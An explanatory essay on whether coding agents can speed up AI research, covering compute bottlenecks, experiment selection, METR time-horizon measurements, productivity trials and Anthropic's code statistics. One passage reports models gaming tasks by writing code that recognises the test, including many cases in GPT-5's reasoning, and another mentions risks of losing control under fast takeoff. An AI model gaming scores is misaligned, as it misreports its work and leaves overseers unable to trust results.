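# Whether AI can accelerate its own research: long coding tasks, the choice of experiments and limits on computing power

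## The argument, and the two premises that would defeat it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build AI models by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data. Each generation of models is better than the last, partly because the company uses more computing power to train it and partly because researchers have found better training methods. Over the past two years, those researchers have handed much of their programming to the models. A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps on its own, can now finish tasks that take a skilled programmer a day or more. People in the field disagree about how much this speeds up work on the next model, and most of the disagreement is about what AI research needs besides code.

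### How a frontier model improves

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and its developers improve on it by repeating a short cycle. Someone has an idea, perhaps a new mixture of training data or a change to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers as it learns. Someone writes the code, and the team runs an experiment, a training or evaluation run to test whether the change improves a model. Often this means training two small models, one with the change and one without, and comparing their scores. The researchers decide whether they believe the result and try the change again on a bigger model. Changes that still work at larger sizes go into the final training run, which produces the model the public uses.

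Experiments on small models save money, but they can miss useful techniques. One of five current or former researchers at leading AI companies interviewed in March 2024 for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) pointed out that some techniques do little for a small model and a great deal for a large one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, may not improve GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. A lab therefore cannot learn everything from small runs, and its experiments take up a lot of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI put about 10% of its research and development compute into final training runs and the other 90% into experiments. Experiment compute is the computing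 power a developer uses for experiments, excluding final training runs and answering users.

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing which ideas to try next. The cycle begins and ends with research, and nearly everything in between is engineering.

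Anthropic says its model Claude already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified, but falls well short of them at choosing goals. Favaro and Clark compare this with how staff advance at the company. A newcomer gets a task, such as repairing an export button. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and has to devise the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can now do much of the second kind of work, but people still do the third.

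Researchers call the highest-level skill "research taste". It is the ability to choose problems and experiments, and to draw the right conclusions from results. Experiment selection is the part of research taste that involves deciding which experiment to run next on a problem already chosen.

People can disagree about how much of AI research is engineering. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) assumes that much of the work is software engineering, ranging from finding optimisations in complex software to designing and testing experiments for training. Anthropic would classify designing experiments as research. Anyone who counts it as engineering will find the case for acceleration easier to accept.

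### The argument in steps

The case that coding agents speed up AI progress goes like this:

1. Coding agents complete longer and longer tasks without help, so each experiment takes less of a researcher's time.
2. With the same staff, a lab can therefore run more experiments.
3. Some share of experiments turns up an improvement, so more experiments mean more improvements.
4. The improvements go into the next model, which is a better coding agent, and the argument starts again from the first step.

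There is plenty of evidence for the first step. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks that take a few seconds. The second and third steps are much harder to check from outside a company. None of the steps requires an AI system to have a good idea.

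Anthropic relies on this feature. Favaro and Clark address the objection that humans still do the most important work, which is choosing what to work on. They reply that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. Between them, they say, progress is mostly incremental: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again", and Claude is good at that. They argue that even if Claude never acquires research taste, a conservative reading of the company's evidence still implies "compounding acceleration", because people can spend most of their time on the single-digit percentage of the work that sets direction while Claude does the rest. Each researcher then directs far more work than before. The evidence includes Anthropic's figures on how much more code its engineers now produce.

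The reasoning does not fully support the word "compounding". Suppose setting direction is 5% of the work and coding agents come to do the other 95% instantly. The work would then go twenty times as fast, which would be an enormous gain, but better coding agents could not speed it up further because people would already be spending all their time on the remaining 5%. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic cites the law and has already run into it, since human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. Without taste, then, the gains can build on one another for a while but must level off, unless later models also shrink the human share.

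A second difficulty in the same passage is that the number of experiments that can run at once depends on chips as well as code, and a coding agent does not supply chips. Favaro and Clark write that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how fast experiments run and how many can run at once. They grant that an experiment still uses compute even when it takes almost no human time, and elsewhere they list a shortage of compute among the things that could stall progress.

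The machine-learning researcher Daniel Paleka reached a similar conclusion by another route in a post titled *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*. He objects to the habit of asking how close AI systems are to doing a whole research project alone. Good ideas are hard to train for, he argues, because evidence that an idea was good is sparse and arrives long afterward. But a company can train directly for many other tasks that shorten a researcher's wait between an idea and its result. His examples include turning instructions into code, guessing correctly what the researcher meant, launching runs and fixing minor failures, checking code for suspicious logic, spotting anomalies in data and alerting researchers when a run goes wrong. These tasks take up much of researchers' time and have clear measures of success. Since people do them at a keyboard, a company can also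 record its own staff and train a model to imitate them.

Paleka's post shows that AI could speed up AI research without being a good researcher, but it contains no measurements, so it doesn't establish how large the speedup would be. A model that fails every test of independent research can still save a human researcher half the week. Whether AI can do research on its own is therefore a separate question from whether it can speed research up, though people often confuse the two.

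Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, agrees that coding assistants have made very hard technical problems approachable, and expects them to bring a year or more of rapid progress. But he does not think this will lead to a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time.

The pace of progress matters because the risks of advanced AI depend partly on how long people have to prepare. Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, warn that compressing years of progress into months could bring dangerous capabilities before the defences against them. AI might speed up the design of a virus and its vaccine equally, but the virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture the vaccine. People would also do less of the research and have less chance to notice a system going wrong, which would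 raise the risk of losing control of it, and whoever got ahead might escape the usual checks on power.

### Where it could fail

One premise that would undercut the argument is that AI does not help to choose experiments. Researchers presumably test their most promising ideas first, so if agents only make it easier to run more experiments, the additional ones will test less promising ideas. How much this matters depends on how widely experiments vary in value. One researcher interviewed by Forethought thought that their value probably follows a power law, in which a few are worth vastly more than the typical one. In that case a lab could double its experiments and gain rather little. Another interviewee doubted that better selection would help much, because many people are already excellent at it and noise in the data limits how good anyone can get. Most benchmarks of AI research do not help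 settle whether AI can choose experiments well, since they set narrow tasks with easily checked answers, a limitation that *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) stresses.

The other premise is compute saturation, which means that experiments already use all the compute available for them, so saving researchers' time would not allow more experiments. One of the five interviewees described this situation in 2024, with a backlog of runs waiting for machines. Most of the five said the main constraint on progress was the time experiments take to run. They also said that for small experiments, the time spent writing code usually costs more than the computing. A lab could therefore be short of chips for its large experiments and of programming time for its small ones at the same time.

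Sceptics also argue for saturation on economic grounds. AI companies are rich, so if programming time were holding them back, they would have hired programmers until it no longer did. This argument has some merit, but good engineers are scarce and expensive, and a company might use ten times as many if they cost almost nothing and worked around the clock. A sensible company buys people and chips in proportions that leave neither idle for long, which suggests that real labs are closer to saturation than to having spare chips.

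Chan and colleagues list further frictions, including diminishing returns as the easy discoveries run out and final training runs that can take three months or more no matter how capable the staff are. These affect how long an acceleration could last and how strong it could be. The two premises are more basic because together they could mean that coding agents speed up only coding.

### A lab in numbers

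A hypothetical lab illustrates what each premise does. Each month it has 4,000 researcher-hours and 1,000,000 GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips used to train AI models). An experiment takes 40 researcher-hours and 5,000 GPU-hours, and one in ten yields an improvement. The lab has enough researcher-hours for 100 experiments and enough GPU-hours for 200, so it runs 100, finds 10 improvements and leaves half its GPU-hours unused.

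If coding agents cut the labour for an experiment from 40 hours to 10, the staff could handle 400 experiments. But the lab has only enough compute for 200, so it finds 20 improvements, which is only twice as many as before even though each experiment takes a quarter of the labour.

From here, more coding help produces no more improvements. Suppose the lab gets better at choosing experiments, so that one in five succeeds. The same 200 experiments now yield 40 improvements. Suppose it also cuts the GPU-hours for each experiment by a fifth, to 4,000, by catching bugs before runs begin and stopping hopeless runs early. The lab can then run 250 experiments on the same chips and find 50 improvements.

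In symbols, with H researcher-hours and G GPU-hours available, h and g of each needed for one experiment, and a success rate p:

improvements = p × the smaller of H/h and G/g

Coding agents lower h, which helps only while H/h is the smaller of the two fractions. Raising p always helps, and lowering g helps when chips are the limit.

A second lab is identical except that it has 500,000 GPU-hours. At the start, its staff and its chips both allow exactly 100 experiments. Making the same changes cumulatively to both labs gives these results.

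| Changes so far | Improvements a month with 1,000,000 GPU-hours | Improvements a month with 500,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Agents cut labour to 10 hours an experiment | 20 | 10 |
| One experiment in five succeeds | 40 | 20 |
| Each experiment uses a fifth less GPU time | 50 | 25 |

The first premise alone reduces the gain. If AI doesn't help the larger lab choose experiments, and the additional 100 test poorer ideas that succeed one time in twenty, they add 5 improvements instead of 10, and the lab finds 15 in total. The gain would disappear only if all the additional experiments were worthless.

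Only the second premise holds for the smaller lab. Faster coding doesn't help it, but it still reaches 25 improvements by choosing better experiments and wasting less compute. The gain disappears when compute is already fully used, the choice of experiments doesn't improve, and each experiment needs as much compute as before.

That condition is stricter than the two premises as people usually state them, for two reasons. First, the choice of experiments can improve even if AI is hopeless at choosing, because people have more time to think about what to run next. In the smaller lab, 100 experiments at 10 hours each leave 3,000 of the 4,000 researcher-hours free for this. Second, much of the work Paleka lists (checking for bugs and watching runs) saves GPU time as well as human time, and AI can do it without being good at choosing experiments.

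How much GPU time could be saved is uncertain. One researcher told Forethought that the gain would be significant if every experiment avoided subtle mistakes, such as asking a misguided question and realising it only after seeing the results. But most of the money goes on large runs, which lose little to bugs because teams have usually found them in smaller runs. Agents also need chips to run on. If agents used 500 GPU-hours per experiment from the larger lab's pool, the ceiling would drop from 200 experiments to 181.

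The five interviewees considered a far more extreme case, in which every employee of their company had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That would multiply labour by 900, while compute grew only at its usual rate. They guessed that AI progress would go between 2 and 20 times faster. Even those who saw compute as the main bottleneck expected the pace to at least double, with much of the gain coming from better use of the same chips. The sample is tiny, the interviewers found it through their own contacts, and they say it best represents researchers who already expect fast progress. The imagined copies also had all the employees' skills, including research taste, so the guesses do not apply to agents that can only code.

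### Labour in place of compute

The invented lab follows a fixed recipe, in which no amount of labour makes up for a missing GPU-hour until somebody changes p or g by hand. Economists have a more flexible way to describe two inputs that can partly stand in for each other. They use a number called the elasticity of substitution, written s here, which measures how easily one input replaces another. The usual formula is:

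Y = (aK^r + (1−a)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (s−1)/s

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research. Y is the pace at which AI software improves, K is compute for research, L is research labour, human or artificial, and a is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much compute counts relative to labour. For convenience, today's level of each quantity can be set to 1 and the two inputs given equal weight, so a is one half.

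If the elasticity is 0.5, then r is −1, and with compute fixed at 1 the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L). Four times the labour gives a pace of 1.6, and sixteen times gives 1.88. As labour grows without limit, 0.5/L approaches zero and Y approaches 1/0.5, or 2, so no number of researchers could more than double the pace.

At an elasticity of 1, r is zero, and the formula as written would require dividing by zero. But as r approaches zero, Y approaches K^a × L^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas form. With equal weights and fixed compute, output is then proportional to the square root of L, so sixteen times the labour gives four times the output. Output has no ceiling, but each further doubling requires adding more labour than the last.

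| Elasticity (s) | r | Pace with 16 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 3.3 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 266 | none |

If the elasticity is below 1, there is always a ceiling, while above 1 labour can replace compute almost freely. But for modest amounts of extra labour, an elasticity of 0.83 gives a pace of 3.3, not far below the 4 that an elasticity of 1 gives. The difference becomes large only when labour has grown hundreds of times over. A coding agent that does the work of a few additional colleagues for each researcher adds far less labour than that, so a lab could speed up noticeably even if there is a ceiling.

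The elasticity in AI research depends largely on the factors that differ between the rows of the lab's table. Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that labour can substitute for running more experiments by designing and selecting them more carefully, for instance by using small trials to improve the large ones. They describe the opposing view as the claim that ideas must eventually be tested in ways that take a lot of compute. If extra labour could neither improve the choice of experiments nor reduce the compute they need, the elasticity would be zero, and Y would equal whichever of K and L was smaller, as in the lab before anyone changed p or g.

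The formula treats all labour as alike, which is a particular weakness when it is applied to coding agents. Estimates of the elasticity, which so far fall on both sides of 1, rely on data from years when all the researchers were human, and human researchers choose experiments as well as code them. An agent that writes excellent code but can't judge which experiments are worth running adds only part of what another researcher would. It would probably substitute for compute less well than those estimates imply, and how much less depends on how well AI can choose experiments.

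## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete

The case for acceleration begins with the claim that coding agents complete longer and longer tasks without help. Most of the public evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent that succeeds is usually several times faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works alone for two hours.

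### How METR computes a time horizon

METR pays people to do a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent and work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

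METR then connects the model to software that lets it run commands and edit files, and has it attempt each task six times. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a score, METR sets a pass mark at about the human level. In RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

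The last step is to fit a curve. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, use logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and the regression finds the h and β that best fit the model's results. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

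The same formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning successes per failure:

odds of success = (h/t)^β

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of almost exactly 1, so the odds of success are 59 divided by the task's length in minutes. An 80% success rate means four successes for each failure, so the task has to be a quarter as long as at 50%. For 99% success, the task would have to take a person well under a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

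The gap can be wider for later models. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That implies a β of about 0.58, a much flatter curve. The formula gives these success rates for both models.

| Time the task takes a person | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
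|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 33% |

Nearly all the improvement is on long tasks. Someone who mostly gave agents five-minute tasks would hardly have noticed it, even though the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with the mixed group. The time a task takes a human is therefore a rough guide to how hard it is for a model.

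### The trend

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which used the same method but increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table shows how the estimates, in minutes, changed for some well-known models.

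| Model | Release | Horizon on original tasks | Horizon on 1.1 tasks | Confidence interval on 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

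After METR added tasks, its estimates of how long a task AI can complete fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of task length fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The measured pace of progress thus depends somewhat on which tasks an evaluator includes.

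Models could soon complete most of the new tasks too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and few such tasks remained. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

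METR responded with longer and harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase in a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

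### How much to trust the hours

The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which now matter most. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Measuring them is expensive because several experts must be paid to spend days on each task, and some will fail. But relying on estimates means that a long horizon depends heavily on somebody's judgement of how long the work would take.

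ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis, treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The trend holds because an error that changes all the human times by the same factor also changes every model's horizon by the same factor. An error that grows with difficulty would be more serious. For instance, if METR's strongest contractors took on the hardest tasks, their quick times would make those tasks look too short and hide some of the growth in the horizons. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

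Time horizon estimates also depend on statistical choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth up to early 2025 was relatively easy to achieve for this reason, but that does not apply to the growth since.

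Models also sometimes cheat by getting a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that recognises the test. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many such cases. METR searches for them with language models and keywords, and several people check the suspicious runs and correct the scores. For Time Horizon 1.1, it also repaired or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. These checks protect the published figure, but a lab that uses the same agents has to do its own, because an agent that games an experiment's score can make a useless change look like an improvement.

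These problems change the estimated number of hours by a factor of two or three at worst. None is nearly large enough to explain the rise from minutes to a day or more in under four years.

### Clean tasks and real work

The 27-hour figure from METR's tasks is harder to translate into time saved inside a company. METR's contractors were new to each task, as a new employee or a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the code would have been faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. At that extreme, an agent that completes a 27-hour task saves the lab's own researcher less than three hours.

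METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, says the measurements reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace human workers, and objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers. Much of his case comes from METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score every task, which leaves less room for judgement. No task involves working with other agents, few carry a severe penalty for a mistake, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin's conclusion goes too far for the question here, since coding agents can speed up research without replacing anyone. But the shortage of tasks that require careful use of a limited resource matters a good deal, because AI researchers have limited compute.

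OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents succeed at its researchers' actual work. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Applying METR's formula to these percentages, with the geometric midpoint of each range as the task length, gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, particularly at 80%, but Naam's own estimate for OpenAI is also 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is nine minutes.

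Naam concludes that AI is improving much more slowly at real work than the benchmarks suggest. The OpenAI data support him at an 80% success rate. At 50%, the tasks AI can complete are much shorter than in METR's measurements, but their length is growing almost as fast. A likely reason for the difference between the 80% and 50% results is that vague instructions and broken tools spoil short tasks as often as long ones, and a more capable model does not fix them.

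In March 2026 Parker Whitfill and colleagues published a study of AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix reported faults in real open-source programs and automated tests check the result. People who maintain such programs rejected about half of the passing changes for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). These problems matter less in a throwaway experiment than in software that thousands of people will use. A researcher testing whether a new optimiser works can tolerate ugly code for a week if it is correct, but the changes that reach the final training run have to meet a higher standard.

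AI models fall similarly short in other office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where she works. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Tasks that are cheap to check

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes software tasks whose results are easy to check from other software tasks. This distinction explains much of the gap between METR's figures and everyday experience. When an agent can test its own work quickly, it can keep trying until it succeeds. For example, an agent translating a program into another language can check whether the new version gives the same outputs as the old one, but it has no similarly quick way to check whether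 an evaluation measures honesty.

How much time an unreliable agent saves also depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task would take a researcher four hours and an agent succeeds half the time. The researcher spends 15 minutes writing instructions and another 15 checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. On average this takes two and a half hours, which saves an hour and a half. If checking takes two hours instead, the average rises to four and a quarter hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

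METR's tasks are mostly quick to check, because a program has to be able to score them. AI companies' training also favours such tasks. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best where a computer can recognise a good result at once, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes. Training a model to come up with good research ideas is much harder, as Paleka argued.

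For its November update, METR therefore added tasks that need judgement. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Nobody has estimated a time horizon for this kind of work, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in it to remain hard to establish.

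### Which parts of an experiment a long horizon covers

A long time horizon is good evidence that an AI can do the parts of research that involve building experiments, running them and fixing them when they break. METR describes its typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem. Much of the work between a researcher's idea and the first result is of this kind.

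Even here, agents' success rates vary widely by task. At OpenAI, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching runs and 25% of those that involved code in the systems that serve models to users.

A long time horizon is much weaker evidence that AI can choose experiments and interpret their results. METR's optimisation tasks involve some choice, since an agent has to decide what to try next to raise its score, but the goal is fixed and the score comes back quickly. A researcher at a lab may wait weeks for one large run, with no score to show whether a different run would have taught the team more.

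## Programmers with and without AI, and Anthropic's eightfold rise in code

A long time horizon does not show how much time an agent saves, because instructing the agent and checking its work also take time. The most direct way to measure the savings is to have people do some of their work with AI and some without, and compare the times. METR has tried this twice. In the first trial, AI slowed programmers down. The second trial had problems because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

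### METR's two trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised controlled trial with 16 programmers. They worked on large open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had contributed to them for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could still work without it, but most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

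The programmers defined their tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not inflate the amount of work. Several earlier studies had counted lines of code or code changes, which can rise merely because AI writes longer code or people split one change into several.

The programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in machine learning had predicted a time saving of 38%, and experts in economics had predicted 39%.

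The slowdown result is now dated, because the models in the trial had time horizons of an hour at most. Becker and colleagues also warned that several of the slowdown's likely causes were particular to the setting. For example, someone who has known a project for five years has less to gain from help than a newcomer. The programmers' misjudgement of how much AI helped them remains more relevant, because much of the other evidence on how much AI helps programmers comes from asking them.

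METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the trial does not rule out that AI made no difference.

METR thinks these figures understate the gain, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made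 it hard to say how long the task had taken.

For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take two hours each with an agent and 20 by hand. Together, the ten take 20 hours with AI and 56 without, so AI cuts the time by almost two-thirds. But if the programmer dreads having to do the two long tasks by hand and submits only the other eight, the trial will show no effect. One participant told METR that they avoided tasks of this kind.

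The second trial is therefore weak evidence that agents had begun to save time by late 2025, and it gives very little indication of how much time they saved. METR is considering other designs, such as giving everyone the same tasks or assigning each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI.

### What users report

Surveys avoid this problem, since nobody has to give up AI to answer one. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

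Both answers can be honest. METR (2026) distinguishes the gain on the tasks people did before they had AI, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of her 40-hour week on data analysis and 10 in meetings. AI halves the analysis time, and she uses the 15 hours saved to have an agent build an interactive dashboard that would have taken her 100 hours by hand.

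Her old tasks now take 25 hours instead of 40, so she does them 1.6 times as fast. Everything she does in her new 40-hour week would have taken 140 hours without AI, or 3.5 times as long. If the dashboard is worth as much to the project as 32 hours of her usual work, she produces 1.8 times as much value as before. If nobody looks at it, she produces no more value than before, even though the week's work would still have taken 140 hours without AI.

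Value is the measure that matters for the pace of research, but it is the hardest to judge. METR's respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At that time, METR's first trial, which involved different people, was finding a slowdown. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about that trial. Seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may also be over-represented.

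### Anthropic's code and its staff poll

Figures from inside an AI company are more directly relevant to the question, though they don't come from an experiment. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. This figure leaves out most throwaway scripts, which are never merged. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

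Staff also merge far more code than they used to. Lines merged per engineer per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024, but rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality, but also says the company does not reward people for writing more lines. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agree.

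Some of the additional work is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to do that, so what the company gained depends on how much trouble the errors were causing rather than on the time saved.

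In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, a model then available only inside the company, as with no AI at all. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the work people do only because AI makes it easy. Anthropic expects the true figure was "somewhat lower", partly because of METR's findings about self-reports.

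### From eight times the code to labour uplift

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR estimated it from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code, without using self-reported productivity.

He treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version, the Cobb-Douglas form, the result depends on two numbers:

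labour uplift = M^c

Here M is how many times more code researchers write, and c is the share of their time that coding took before AI. If coding took half their time and they now write eight times as much code, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. Kwa chose one half because it was about the median of what people told him was reasonable. A share of one quarter would give an uplift of 1.7, one third would give exactly 2, and three-quarters would give 4.8.

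The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, that AI writes no more lines for the same job than a person would, and that AI helps only with code. The last assumption makes the estimate too low. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Cobb-Douglas also fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at 1. Kwa tried other values, assuming that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. For each value, he calculated how much faster coding must have become for researchers to choose to write eight times as much code.

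| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed of coding compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

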